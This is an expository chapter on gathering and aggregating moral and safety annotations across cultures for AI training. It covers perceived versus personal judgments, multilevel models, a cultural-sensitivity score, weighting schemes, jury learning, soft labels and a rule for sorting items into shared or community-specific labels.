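Yao and colleagues asked participants for their own judgments and for the judgments they thought their community would make. The researchers told them to keep the two separate and to base the community judgments on what they had observed, not on stereotypes. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same.

Culture-conditioned labels can be false when annotators report what they think their community believes. Suppose 40 percent of people in country B privately think the son did wrong, but 80 percent believe their community condemns him. The label "wrong, according to most people in B" would then be false, even though most annotators honestly reported that B condemns him. People may misjudge their neighbors because those who approve of the son keep quiet. Yao and colleagues warn that perceived-community judgments can exaggerate highly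 visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people privately value.

These judgments still help predict what the son's relatives will say, but personal judgments are better evidence of what people in B themselves think. A developer should ask the two questions separately and store the perspective with each answer. When the answers differ a lot, a model could tell the son that many people privately agree with him but expect others to disagree.

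Yao and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for participants. When the team told a model which culture or demographic group to represent, its answers came closer to the human ones, but random subsets of real participants matched them much better. The simulated participants also varied less than the real ones. They resembled adults under 45 more than older people, and in Singapore they resembled Chinese, Malay and Indian participants more than members of smaller groups, such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture tested, the simulations were closer to what participants said their community thought than to participants' own views. A developer who simulated people in B would probably get the views that people there attribute to their community, and miss many of the people who privately side with the son.

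### Answers that nobody offers

An annotator who has to choose between a chatbot's answers can't express a view that none of them contains. Suppose the son asks a chatbot for advice, and all four answers tell him, in different words, to follow his heart. An annotator who thinks he should obey his father will probably pick the most polite one. The dataset then records that she prefers an answer supporting the son.

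In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, measured how common this problem is. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to reflect different values; for example, one might be traditional, one secular and one balanced. The fourth was a model's ordinary answer, and the main analysis left out the cases where people chose it.

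The researchers used each person's answers to place them on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. In every country, the average person was near the middle, but many people fell in each of the four quadrants. The team then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, almost all the models had average scores in the quadrant that combines secular and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

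Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers align with only 41 percent of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two axes, not how often people got the answer they wanted. The other 59 percent preferred answers that were, on average, more traditional than those of the most traditional model, or more focused on survival than those of the most survival-oriented one.

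The 59 percent figure may be somewhat too high because each person made few choices. About 70 percent of the requests concerned these two axes, so each participant saw around 14 such requests, perhaps seven per axis. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would average 0.5, give or take about 0.15. Chance will therefore have made some people look more traditional than they are, but it can't explain why 21 models all leaned the same way.

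### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually get four candidates by having a model answer the same request four times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across the models, only 15 percent of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one with survival values. If each answer has the same independent chance *p* of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. A result of 15 percent implies that *p* is about 4 percent. Raising the figure to 60 percent would take about 23 answers per request, which is too many to expect annotators to read. More randomness doesn't reliably help either, because a model can vary its wording without changing the values its answers express.

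Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with survival values from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction mentioned neither. Answers that one model wrote this way were also more useful than ordinary answers from all 21 models for teaching a model different preferences.

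The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. Annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in their own words, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. Ten people split evenly across five countries would be only two per country, so many of these sets may still have too few annotators to compare countries.

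The method is inexpensive and clearly better than repeated sampling, but 40 percent of sets still lacked a traditional answer. Another language model made these measurements, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80 to 91 percent of the time. A model may also write a caricature of a traditional answer. If it writes that the son must obey because "elders are always right", annotators in B may reject the answer even though they agree with the father. A developer can reduce this risk by having people in B write or edit some of the candidates, and by letting annotators choose "none of these" and write their own answer.

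### Why people prefer an answer

Even a varied set of answers doesn't show why someone chose one of them. Yao and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons people gave for preferring an answer in PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. Each person could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
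| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with their values | 11.4% |

The last figure probably understates the role of values, because people may call an answer helpful when they agree with it. The answers may also have been too alike for values to matter much. Yao and colleagues tried to test this by sorting the pairs of answers according to how much their values differed. Values came up in 5.7 percent of the feedback on the most similar quarter of pairs and 10.4 percent on the most different quarter, with higher figures in between. But Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's answers vary little in values, so even the most different pairs may not have differed much. Either way, a developer can't treat a choice between two answers as a moral judgment.

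A verdict without a reason is also ambiguous. In Re3Culture, one participant from Singapore and one from China both said that media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about social harm and public order, so they might disagree about a true report that causes panic.

### What to ask instead

Re3Culture's participants ranked the values that mattered in a situation, wrote an answer based on them, and listed responses that people should avoid. A developer could adapt this for the son's case:

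1. Could this happen where you live, and would people there consider it important?
2. Did the son do something wrong?
3. Which values matter most in this case? Rank them, and add any that are missing from the list.
4. What should a chatbot tell the son if he asks for advice?
5. What should it avoid telling him?
6. What would most people in your community say about the second question?

The fourth question lets annotators give an answer that no model would have suggested. The fifth can reveal limits on what they will accept from a chatbot, which a choice between answers would hide. An annotator may side with the father but object to a chatbot that calls the son selfish. If the developer also needs annotators to choose between ready-made answers, they can rate each answer once for how well it is written and again for whether they agree with it.

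Yao and colleagues offer some evidence that ranking values is worthwhile. A language model judged that 95.3 percent of participants' written answers fit the values they had chosen. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5 percent, so the order carries some information. But the model still judged that most answers fit, which suggests that the ranking often makes little visible difference, or that the model couldn't detect the difference.

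These questions take much longer than a yes-or-no verdict. In UniMoral, annotators who answered a full set of questions about each dilemma judged seven dilemmas, while those who only chose an action judged thirty. So a developer who collects ratings in two rounds could save the longer questions for the second round. That round could also include a few items on which countries agree, in case people agree for different reasons.

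## Telling cultural disagreement from chance and individual difference

Suppose annotators rate a comment from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), and the average is 1.1 in country A and 1.6 in country B. The gap could reflect a cultural difference, or B's annotators might be older or happen to include a few unusually strict people. A developer who stores separate labels for A and B without checking may be recording differences in who was recruited rather than in culture.

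### Building the model term by term

A multilevel model is a regression that separates these explanations. In words, it says:

rating = average + item + annotator + demographics + culture + error

The average is the mean of all ratings. The item term is how far above or below that mean annotators tend to rate a particular comment. Including it keeps a country from looking stricter than it is just because its annotators happened to see more slurs. The annotator term accounts for one person's habit of giving high or low ratings to everything. The demographic terms cover average differences between age groups, genders and, where the dataset records them, ethnicities. The culture term is the average difference that remains between countries or cultural zones. The error covers everything else, including careless clicks and one person's particular reaction to one comment.

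Saakyan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the eight safety datasets in their survey. In D3CODE, before they added demographics and culture to the model, differences between comments accounted for 22 percent of the variance, differences between annotators for 22 percent, and error for 56 percent. These shares depend on the model, and *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* attributed a larger share to individuals in the same pool.

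The model doesn't take each annotator's average at face value. It assumes that strictness follows a bell curve, and pulls its estimate for each person toward the middle when there is little evidence. With D3CODE's variances (0.43 for annotators and 1.11 for error), the estimate for someone who rates *n* comments one point above expectation is

0.43 / (0.43 + 1.11/*n*).

After one comment, the model estimates that this person is 0.28 points stricter than average. After 35 comments, the estimate is 0.93.

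The annotator term also keeps the model from overestimating how much independent evidence the ratings provide. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that ordinary regression assumes ratings are independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Analysis of variance, another common method, can't handle the overlapping groups in a crossed design, where each person rates many items and each item has many raters.

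Annotators' general strictness accounts for 0.43/(0.43 + 1.11), or 28 percent, of the variance among ratings of the same D3CODE comment. Each annotator supplied about 34 usable ratings, so dividing the number of ratings by 1 + 33 × 0.28, or about 10, gives the equivalent number of independent ratings for comparing countries. D3CODE's 139,184 usable ratings therefore contain roughly as much information about countries as one rating each from 14,000 people.

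### A clear effect that explains little

When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zones to a model that used only demographics, its fit improved by more than chance would readily explain in six of the eight datasets. But adding the zones reduced the variance between annotators by only 4.6 percent on average.

Both results can be true. The first tests whether zones differ at all, and a large enough dataset can detect a very small difference. The second measures how much of the difference between people the zones explain. In D3CODE, annotators in the African-Islamic zone gave ratings 0.30 points higher than those in the English-speaking zone, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.36, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But annotators within a zone typically differed from their zone's average by about 0.64 points. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random annotator from the African-Islamic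 zone is stricter than a random one from the English-speaking zone only about 63 percent of the time.

The average of 4.6 percent also depends heavily on one dataset, CulturalFrames. Accounting for zones reduced the variance between annotators by 18.5 percent in CulturalFrames and by an average of 2.7 percent in the other seven datasets. Annotators from each culture in CulturalFrames judged their own set of images, so some of the apparent difference between cultures may come from the images.

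Demographic differences between annotators can hide a cultural difference as well as make one appear where none exists. In CREHate, a dataset of toxic text, annotators outside the English-speaking zone had 1.08 times the odds of calling a text harmful as those inside it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for ethnicity, age and gender raised the figure to 1.28. Black annotators were less likely than white annotators to call a text harmful, and many Black annotators were probably outside the English-speaking zone, so the two effects nearly canceled out before the adjustment.

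The effect of a demographic trait may also depend on culture. In D3CODE, women's ratings were 0.26 points higher than men's in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. A model with a single gender term for the whole world estimates a gap of 0.07 points, which fits neither zone. D3CODE was the only dataset in which letting the effects of traits vary by culture clearly improved the predictions. It is also the largest, and Saakyan and colleagues suggest that the others may have been too small to detect such variation.

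More fundamentally, the 5 percent doesn't show that culture hardly matters, because the culture term shifts all of a zone's ratings by the same amount. Suppose people in B rate a son's refusal of his father's choice of wife one point worse than people in A do, while people in A rate the father's threats one point worse. The two gaps cancel, so the culture term is zero and the model treats both disagreements as error. None of the models that Saakyan and colleagues compared has a term for how a particular culture reacts to a particular item. A developer with a crossed design and enough annotators per country could add one.

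### The ecological fallacy

Even a large difference between groups can be a poor guide to what individual members think. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group average. If 80 percent of people in B condemn the son, a chatbot that assumes every user from B condemns him will be wrong about one in five.

Homan and colleagues give an example from a single country. A user told a chatbot that they were going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Seventy percent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of white raters. The history of racial violence in the United States makes this large gap easy to understand, but guessing each rater's answer from their race would still be wrong for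 roughly a third of each group.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's group helps a model predict that person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. They then added a shared layer for each group, with groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random.

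The real groups did not significantly improve on the baseline or the random groups. For women's labels, the baseline scored 62.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. This was a demanding test, because the baseline had already learned from each person's previous labels. Group membership could still help predict the answers of someone who hasn't labeled anything yet.

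Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues later tested that case too in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), combining five datasets on offensiveness, safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment, with 2,614 annotators in all. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's labels from the text plus either the annotator's age, gender, race and education or a unique ID number. When the model had seen other labels by the same people, demographics helped a little and ID numbers helped much more. For new annotators, neither gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone.

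Demographics mainly helped the model predict labels from people whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset. If a pool contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. In such cases, the model learned how one person labels texts, but little about women, Hispanic people or graduates in general.

Neither study tested culture. The first had only American annotators, and the second did not include country among its traits. But the small effect of cultural zones suggests that country would have a similar problem. This counts against using culture-conditioned labels to guess what a particular user thinks, but not against the labels themselves, which describe what most people in a community think.

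### A score for single items

A developer has to look at items one at a time to decide which need several verdicts. Saakyan and colleagues propose a score for this. They group annotators by the four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel map and treat an item as culturally sensitive if the annotators in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe.

Suppose *k* of *n* annotators in a quadrant call an item unsafe. Before counting the votes, the method treats every possible unsafe rate in that quadrant, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After the votes, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. This distribution gives *H*, the probability that more than half the people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. *H* also equals the chance of getting at most *k* heads in *n* + 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is easier to calculate.

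The score for a quadrant is then

*S* = *H* for that quadrant × (1 − *H*) for each of the others.

*S* is the probability that a given quadrant would call the item unsafe while all the others would call it safe, assuming the quadrants are independent. An item counts as culturally sensitive if *S* is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

A commenter in D3CODE called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how many more decades it would need to "wise up". All five annotators from the traditional, self-expression quadrant rated the comment harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. For the first group, *H* is the chance of at most five heads in six tosses, which is 1 − 1/64, or 0.984. For the second, it is the chance of no heads in nine tosses, which is 1/512, or 0.002. The score is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98. Ratings from a third quadrant would lower the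 score.

Annotators in the secular, self-expression quadrant are sometimes the less tolerant ones. A comment in CREHate praised Uganda for fighting back against "violent homosexuality". Eleven of the 15 annotators in that quadrant called the comment harmful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant. The score for these two quadrants is about 0.86.

These examples are unusually clear. Only about 0.07 percent of the D3CODE comments that the researchers could score, or three comments, scored above 0.95.

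### What the 10 percent figure counts

Saakyan and colleagues report that, in most of the datasets, roughly 10 percent of the items they could score, both safe and unsafe, are culturally sensitive. They conclude that a pool without enough cultural variety could miss about 10 percent of unsafe items, but they did not calculate the figure from unsafe items alone.

Culturally sensitive items can make up a much larger share of the unsafe items than of the whole dataset. In DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations, the secular, self-expression quadrant would probably call 127 conversations unsafe and the traditional, survival quadrant 223. Depending on how much these lists overlap, they contain 246 to 350 different conversations in total. The 130 culturally sensitive conversations are 13 percent of the dataset, but 37 to 53 percent of this combined list. In D3CODE, where most comments are unsafe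 for at least one quadrant, the same calculation gives roughly 11 to 18 percent.

The number of items a pool would miss depends on whom it leaves out. Of the 485 sensitive comments in D3CODE, 289 were unsafe only for the traditional, survival quadrant and 12 only for the secular, survival quadrant. A pool from the secular, self-expression quadrant alone would miss 359 of the 485, which is 8 percent of all scored comments. It would also miss any comments that two or three of the other quadrants call unsafe, which the definition of "sensitive" excludes.

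The definition of "unsafe" is also very broad. For datasets with rating scales, Saakyan and colleagues generally counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, to miss as few harmful items as possible. In D3CODE, a 1 out of 4 therefore counts the same as a 4. They raised the cutoff to 3 for the dataset on the severity of harmful topics, because otherwise every item would have counted as unsafe.

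A low cutoff makes the score sensitive to how people use the scale. In D3CODE, annotators in the traditional, survival quadrant gave ratings 0.27 points higher on average than those in the secular, self-expression quadrant. If they tend to answer 1 where others answer 0, many mild comments will count as unsafe only in their ratings, even if no comment offends them in particular. This may partly explain why nearly 60 percent of the sensitive comments come from that quadrant. A developer can check this by raising the cutoff to 2 and seeing which comments remain.

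Finally, the share of items counted as culturally sensitive depends on how much certainty is required. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the average share fell from 10.5 to 3.4 percent. The excluded items may still be culturally sensitive, because too few votes can also produce a low score. With three annotators in each of four quadrants, even the clearest possible split scores only 0.77. In DICES-990, which has about 52 ratings per conversation, 7.5 percent of conversations scored above 0.7.

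### How many items chance would flag

Some items would pass the 0.5 threshold even if the quadrants didn't differ. Suppose each of the four quadrants has three annotators, the minimum for a quadrant to count, and 30 percent of people in every quadrant consider an item unsafe. *H* is 0.06 if none of the three annotators calls the item unsafe, 0.31 if one does, 0.69 if two do and 0.94 if all three do. Only three patterns of votes score above 0.5.

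| Unsafe votes in one quadrant | Unsafe votes in the other three | Score | Chance of this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0, 0 and 0 | 0.77 | 0.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 1, 0 and 0 | 0.57 | 1.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 0, 0 and 0 | 0.57 | 3.1% |

For the last row, the chance that exactly two of a quadrant's three people call the item unsafe is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 0.189. The chance that none of the other nine people do is 0.7⁹, or 0.040. Multiplying these together, and by four because any of the four quadrants could be the one that differs, gives 3.1 percent. The three rows add up to about 5 percent. In the most common kind of false alarm, only two of the 12 people object to the item, and both happen to be in the same quadrant.

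More annotators don't necessarily solve the problem, since the same calculation gives about 6 percent with eight people in each quadrant. The stricter threshold of 0.7 helps much more. Chance alone would then flag about 0.4 percent of items with three people per quadrant and 1 percent with eight.

This illustration shows only that chance could produce a sizable part of a 10 percent figure and would be less likely to produce a 3 percent figure. It does not estimate how many of the published items are false alarms, because real items have different unsafe rates and real quadrants have different numbers of annotators.

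A developer can estimate the chance rate for a dataset by shuffling, much as Orlikowski and colleagues did with their random groups. The developer randomly reassigns annotators to quadrants, keeping each person's ratings together, and counts how many items score above 0.5. The average over a few hundred repetitions is the number of items to expect if quadrants made no difference. If 11 percent of items exceed 0.5 with the real quadrants and 5 percent with shuffled ones, cultural differences probably account for about 6 percentage points. Shuffling doesn't show which flagged items reflect cultural differences, so the developer still needs new annotators to judge those items.

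### Whether a model can find these items

Recruiting annotators in every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the judgments of annotators from each one. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990. They also gave two small reasoning models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash, a description of the cultural map and asked them to answer as an annotator from each quadrant would.

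They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's "unsafe" answers that are right with the share of unsafe items it identifies. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of items that are unsafe. The models beat this program on CREHate and DICES-990. The program was easy to beat on DICES-990, where only 13 percent of the test conversations were unsafe for the secular, self-expression quadrant and it would score 0.22. On D3CODE, which had judgments from all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently beat the program. They scored about the same as it did, or lower, for the two quadrants most underrepresented in existing pools.

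Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't replace annotators from different cultures. That is sensible for the models they tested, but larger ones might do better. Some of the errors may also be in the labels. Three annotators can misrepresent their quadrant by chance, and a model that predicts the quadrant's real view is then marked wrong.

The researchers also tried the easier task of flagging items for human review. They trained the two small models to tell the 485 sensitive comments in D3CODE from 485 comments that all quadrants considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Since half the comments were sensitive, labeling every comment sensitive would have scored 0.67. Only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant, and narrowly so.

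A modest improvement can still save money. Suppose a model with an F1 of 0.72 finds 75 percent of the sensitive comments. It must then also flag about a third of the safe ones. In a batch of 100 comments, 11 of them sensitive, it would flag about 38, catching eight of the sensitive ones and missing three. A random selection of 38 would catch about four.

The test also left out comments that every quadrant considers unsafe. Models trained to find sensitive comments picked these out better than chance too, so they may partly detect mild offensiveness instead of disagreement between cultures. In a real dataset, they would probably select many comments that everyone agrees about for annotators to rate. Training on D3CODE also didn't help the models find sensitive items in CREHate or DICES-990. A developer with a new kind of item would therefore have to collect ratings from several quadrants first,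 and could then use a model to choose which remaining items to send to more people.

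## Turning ratings from several countries into labels

When a developer pools answers from several countries into one label, the label depends on whom the developer hired, as the son's case showed. Suppose 20 percent of people in country A and 80 percent in country B call an act wrong. If 90 percent of the annotators come from A, 26 percent of the pool would call the act wrong (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the label would be "acceptable". If 80 percent come from B, the figure would be 68 percent and the label would be "wrong".

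One comment in D3CODE asks whether growing American support for "adultery (abortion, same sex marriage, even theft)" changes God's law. Davani and colleagues report that majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions called it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. Another comment told Trump supporters to defend a "child predator Christian." Majorities in the Arab and North American regions found this one inoffensive, while majorities in Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa found it offensive. Some of these majorities may be only two people out of three, but a developer can't assume that the same regions will always be the strict ones.

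### Three ways to weight the answers

Weighting makes some answers count more than others. Suppose country A has 50 million people and country B has 150 million, and the developer hired 90 annotators in A and 10 in B.

| What counts equally | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expected share who call the act wrong | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator | 90% | 10% | 26% | acceptable |
| Each country | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
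| Each inhabitant | 25% | 75% | 65% | wrong |

Counting each annotator equally assumes that the pool already has the right mix of people, but the mix often depends on where a survey panel had members. Counting each country equally gives every nation the same say, as in the United Nations General Assembly. Each inhabitant of A then has three times the influence of an inhabitant of B, and if B split into two countries, its people's share of the weight would rise from half to two thirds. Counting each inhabitant equally avoids this but lets a few large countries decide most labels. A developer could instead count only the model's users, but that would exclude a son who doesn't use the chatbot even if his father does.

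Survey researchers have a standard formula for such adjustments, which Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied to annotators:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool.

In the example, an annotator in A gets a weight of 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28, and one in B gets 0.75/0.1, or 7.5. To weight countries equally, the developer replaces both population shares with 0.5. PAIR rounds the weights and copies answers from underrepresented groups until the proportions are about right.

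Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on real ratings of 3,000 tweets. They assumed that half the population took offense more easily than the other half, then removed half of the more easily offended annotators from the pool. For offensive language, copying the answers of the remaining easily offended annotators made the model's predicted probabilities about as accurate as those from a representative pool. The skewed pool had hardly affected yes-or-no accuracy even without copying. For hate speech, which was much rarer, copying didn't help overall, though it seemed to help on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

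Weighting can't replace missing annotators. In the example, each person in B counts as much as 27 people in A, so one careless answer in B can badly distort the result. The pool of 100 gives roughly the same precision as only 18 equally weighted annotators, calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If B's ten annotators are all fluent English speakers, weighting also magnifies any bias from that selection.

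Developers sometimes also weight annotators by estimated reliability. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes this as standard procedure. It is risky for moral labels if "reliable" means agreeing with the majority. In the pool with 90 annotators from A, people from A would match the majority label 80 percent of the time on acts like this one, and people from B only 20 percent. The developer would then give B's annotators less weight because they disagree with A's.

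### What to store

The same answers can go into a dataset in several formats. The severity scores below are invented and run from 0 to 4.

| Format | Entry for the act | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | "acceptable" or "wrong", depending on the weights | All disagreement |
| One verdict per community | A: acceptable; B: wrong | The minority in each country |
| Distribution of answers | A: 20% wrong; B: 80% wrong | How bad people consider the act |
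| Verdict with severity | A: acceptable, 0.4; B: wrong, 2.6 | How far individuals differ from the average |

Researchers call a single recorded answer a hard label and a distribution of answers a soft label. A soft label that merges countries can mislead, because an act that most people condemn in one country and accept in another could get 50 percent "wrong" with equal weights, the same as an act that splits opinion evenly within each country. An average severity score has a similar problem, since a middling average can mean that everyone finds the act moderately bad or that half find it harmless and half find it terrible. Storing every annotator's answer is safest, because the developer can calculate any of these formats from the answers but can't recover the answers from a single verdict.

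### Choosing a jury

If individual answers are kept, a developer can also decide later whose opinions should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new text, based on that person's other ratings and the groups they belong to. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six people from country A and six from country B. The system draws many matching juries, predicts each juror's rating, and returns the median jury's verdict. It also shows how often the other juries would have decided differently.

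If *j* of 12 jurors come from B, the expected share who call the act wrong is 0.2 + 0.6 × *j*/12. This share exceeds one half once B has seven seats. The system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a developer who gave B five seats would learn that two more could change the label. Juries can also vary by topic. For items about arranged marriage, the developer could reserve four seats for people whose parents tried to arrange their marriages.

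Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset's own pool. The new juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on merged labels. The annotator traits included race, politics and religion but not country, so it isn't clear how well the method would predict the ratings of jurors in different countries.

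A jury is a set of weights that the developer has to choose openly. That makes the choice easier to criticize, but it isn't a reason to give B six seats instead of seven.

### Training on the distribution

Soft labels preserve disagreement among annotators without requiring a model to predict each annotator's answers. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained the same kinds of classifier on majority labels and on full distributions. The tasks were rating politeness, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying ambiguous images. Soft labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any task, and they improved it on the sentence-pair task. They also brought the predicted distributions closer to the annotators' answers, as measured by KL divergence. This is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers, where *p* is the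 share of annotators who gave an answer and *q* is the model's prediction, and it is zero when the two match. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32 percent, but its results for the three tasks are reductions of 32, 13 and 16 percent, which average about 20.

The benefits are less clear in a study closer to moral judgment. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34 percent. Bazaid and Zubiaga then compared soft and hard labels in eight combinations of model and test set. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments in seven combinations, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The soft labels apparently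 made the models less certain about everything, which is a real drawback for a developer who wants a model to be firm about poisoning wells and uncertain about family quarrels.

None of the models reliably identified the comments that annotators disagreed about. The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist. On most test sets, it identified contested comments no better than a simple model based on word frequencies. A developer therefore can't replace asking several people with measuring a model's uncertainty.

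Soft labels are also unreliable when they come from only a few votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a model on one vote at a time. For example, if two annotators say "wrong" and one says "acceptable", the model trains on each answer in turn instead of on a single target of two-thirds "wrong". The average penalty is the same, but with five or ten votes per image, the model's predictions came somewhat closer to the full set of human answers than they did with soft labels. With all the votes, the two methods did about equally well. The study used one set of images and five training runs per setting, so the advantage may not carry over to moral labels.

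*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted both the distribution of annotators' answers and each annotator's own answer, on tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. One team got competitive results on the distributions by predicting each annotator's answer first and then merging the predictions (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions more than the other traits it used. Both results are reasons to keep a code and a country for each annotator, though none of the tasks involved moral verdicts.

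### A rule for sorting items

A scheme that mixes universal and culture-specific labels still needs a rule for sorting items. The sensitivity score that Saakyan and colleagues propose identifies items that only one group considers unsafe, but the rule must also identify items on which raters agree, items that divide raters within a group, and items that lack evidence.

The rule below starts with a 95 percent interval for the share of each community that would call the act wrong. If a share *p* of *n* annotators say so, the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual margin of error in small samples, is

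[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

A community is clear if its whole interval is above 60 percent ("wrong") or below 40 percent ("acceptable"). It is split if it isn't clear and its whole interval lies between 30 and 70 percent. Otherwise, the evidence is too thin. The developer then sorts the item:

1. If the evidence from any community is too thin, hire more annotators there.
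2. If every community is clear and they agree, store one shared label.
3. If every community is split, record a dispute and store the distributions.
4. In all other cases, store a separate label for each community. The label for a split community is "disputed".

Items covered by a rights floor are an exception. For these, the floor determines what the model should do, and the developer stores the votes only as a record of opinion.

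The cutoffs are judgment calls. Someone who worries more about imposing a verdict on a minority could raise the 60 percent cutoff to 75. Even with these cutoffs, three annotators are never enough, because the interval for three unanimous annotators runs from 44 to 100 percent. A community needs agreement from at least 6 of 6 annotators, 24 of 30, or 70 of 100 to count as clear. Communities where about 65 percent call the act wrong are the hardest to sort and can take around 350 annotators. The developer should set a spending limit and mark items that reach it as undetermined.

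Shared labels become harder to get as the number of countries grows. Suppose 80 percent of people in each of 20 countries call an act wrong. With 30 annotators per country, each country has a 61 percent chance of counting as clear, so the chance that all 20 do is about 1 in 20,000 (0.607²⁰). With 100 annotators per country, the chance that all 20 do rises to about 88 percent. If 95 percent of people in each country call the act wrong, that chance is about 99 percent even with 30 annotators per country. With small samples, the rule therefore gives shared labels only to acts that nearly everyone condemns or nearly everyone accepts.

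### The rule applied to five items

These items and counts are invented. The brackets show the 95 percent intervals.

| Item | A: called it wrong | B: called it wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man deliberately poisons a village well | 97 of 100 (92–99%) | 95 of 100 (89–98%) | Shared label: wrong |
| A woman takes a stranger's bag, believing it is hers | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | More annotators in both countries |
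| A man eats dog meat, which is taboo in B | 6 of 100 (3–12%) | 88 of 100 (80–93%) | A: acceptable; B: wrong |
| A 20-year-old refuses her mother's order to come home for a holiday | 46 of 100 (37–56%) | 55 of 100 (45–64%) | Disputed in both |
| A man beats a neighbor who insulted his mother | 91 of 100 (84–95%) | 24 of 100 (17–33%) | Rights floor; votes stored as opinion |

Merging the two countries' votes would hide the difference between the third and fourth items. In the merged votes, 47 percent condemn the man who eats dog meat and 50.5 percent condemn the daughter, so a majority vote would label him "acceptable" and her "wrong". The shares are almost the same, but the countries hold opposite views on the dog meat, while each is divided over the daughter. A model could give the arguments on both sides of the daughter's case wherever the user lives, and could tell a visitor to B that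 most people there would object to eating dog meat.

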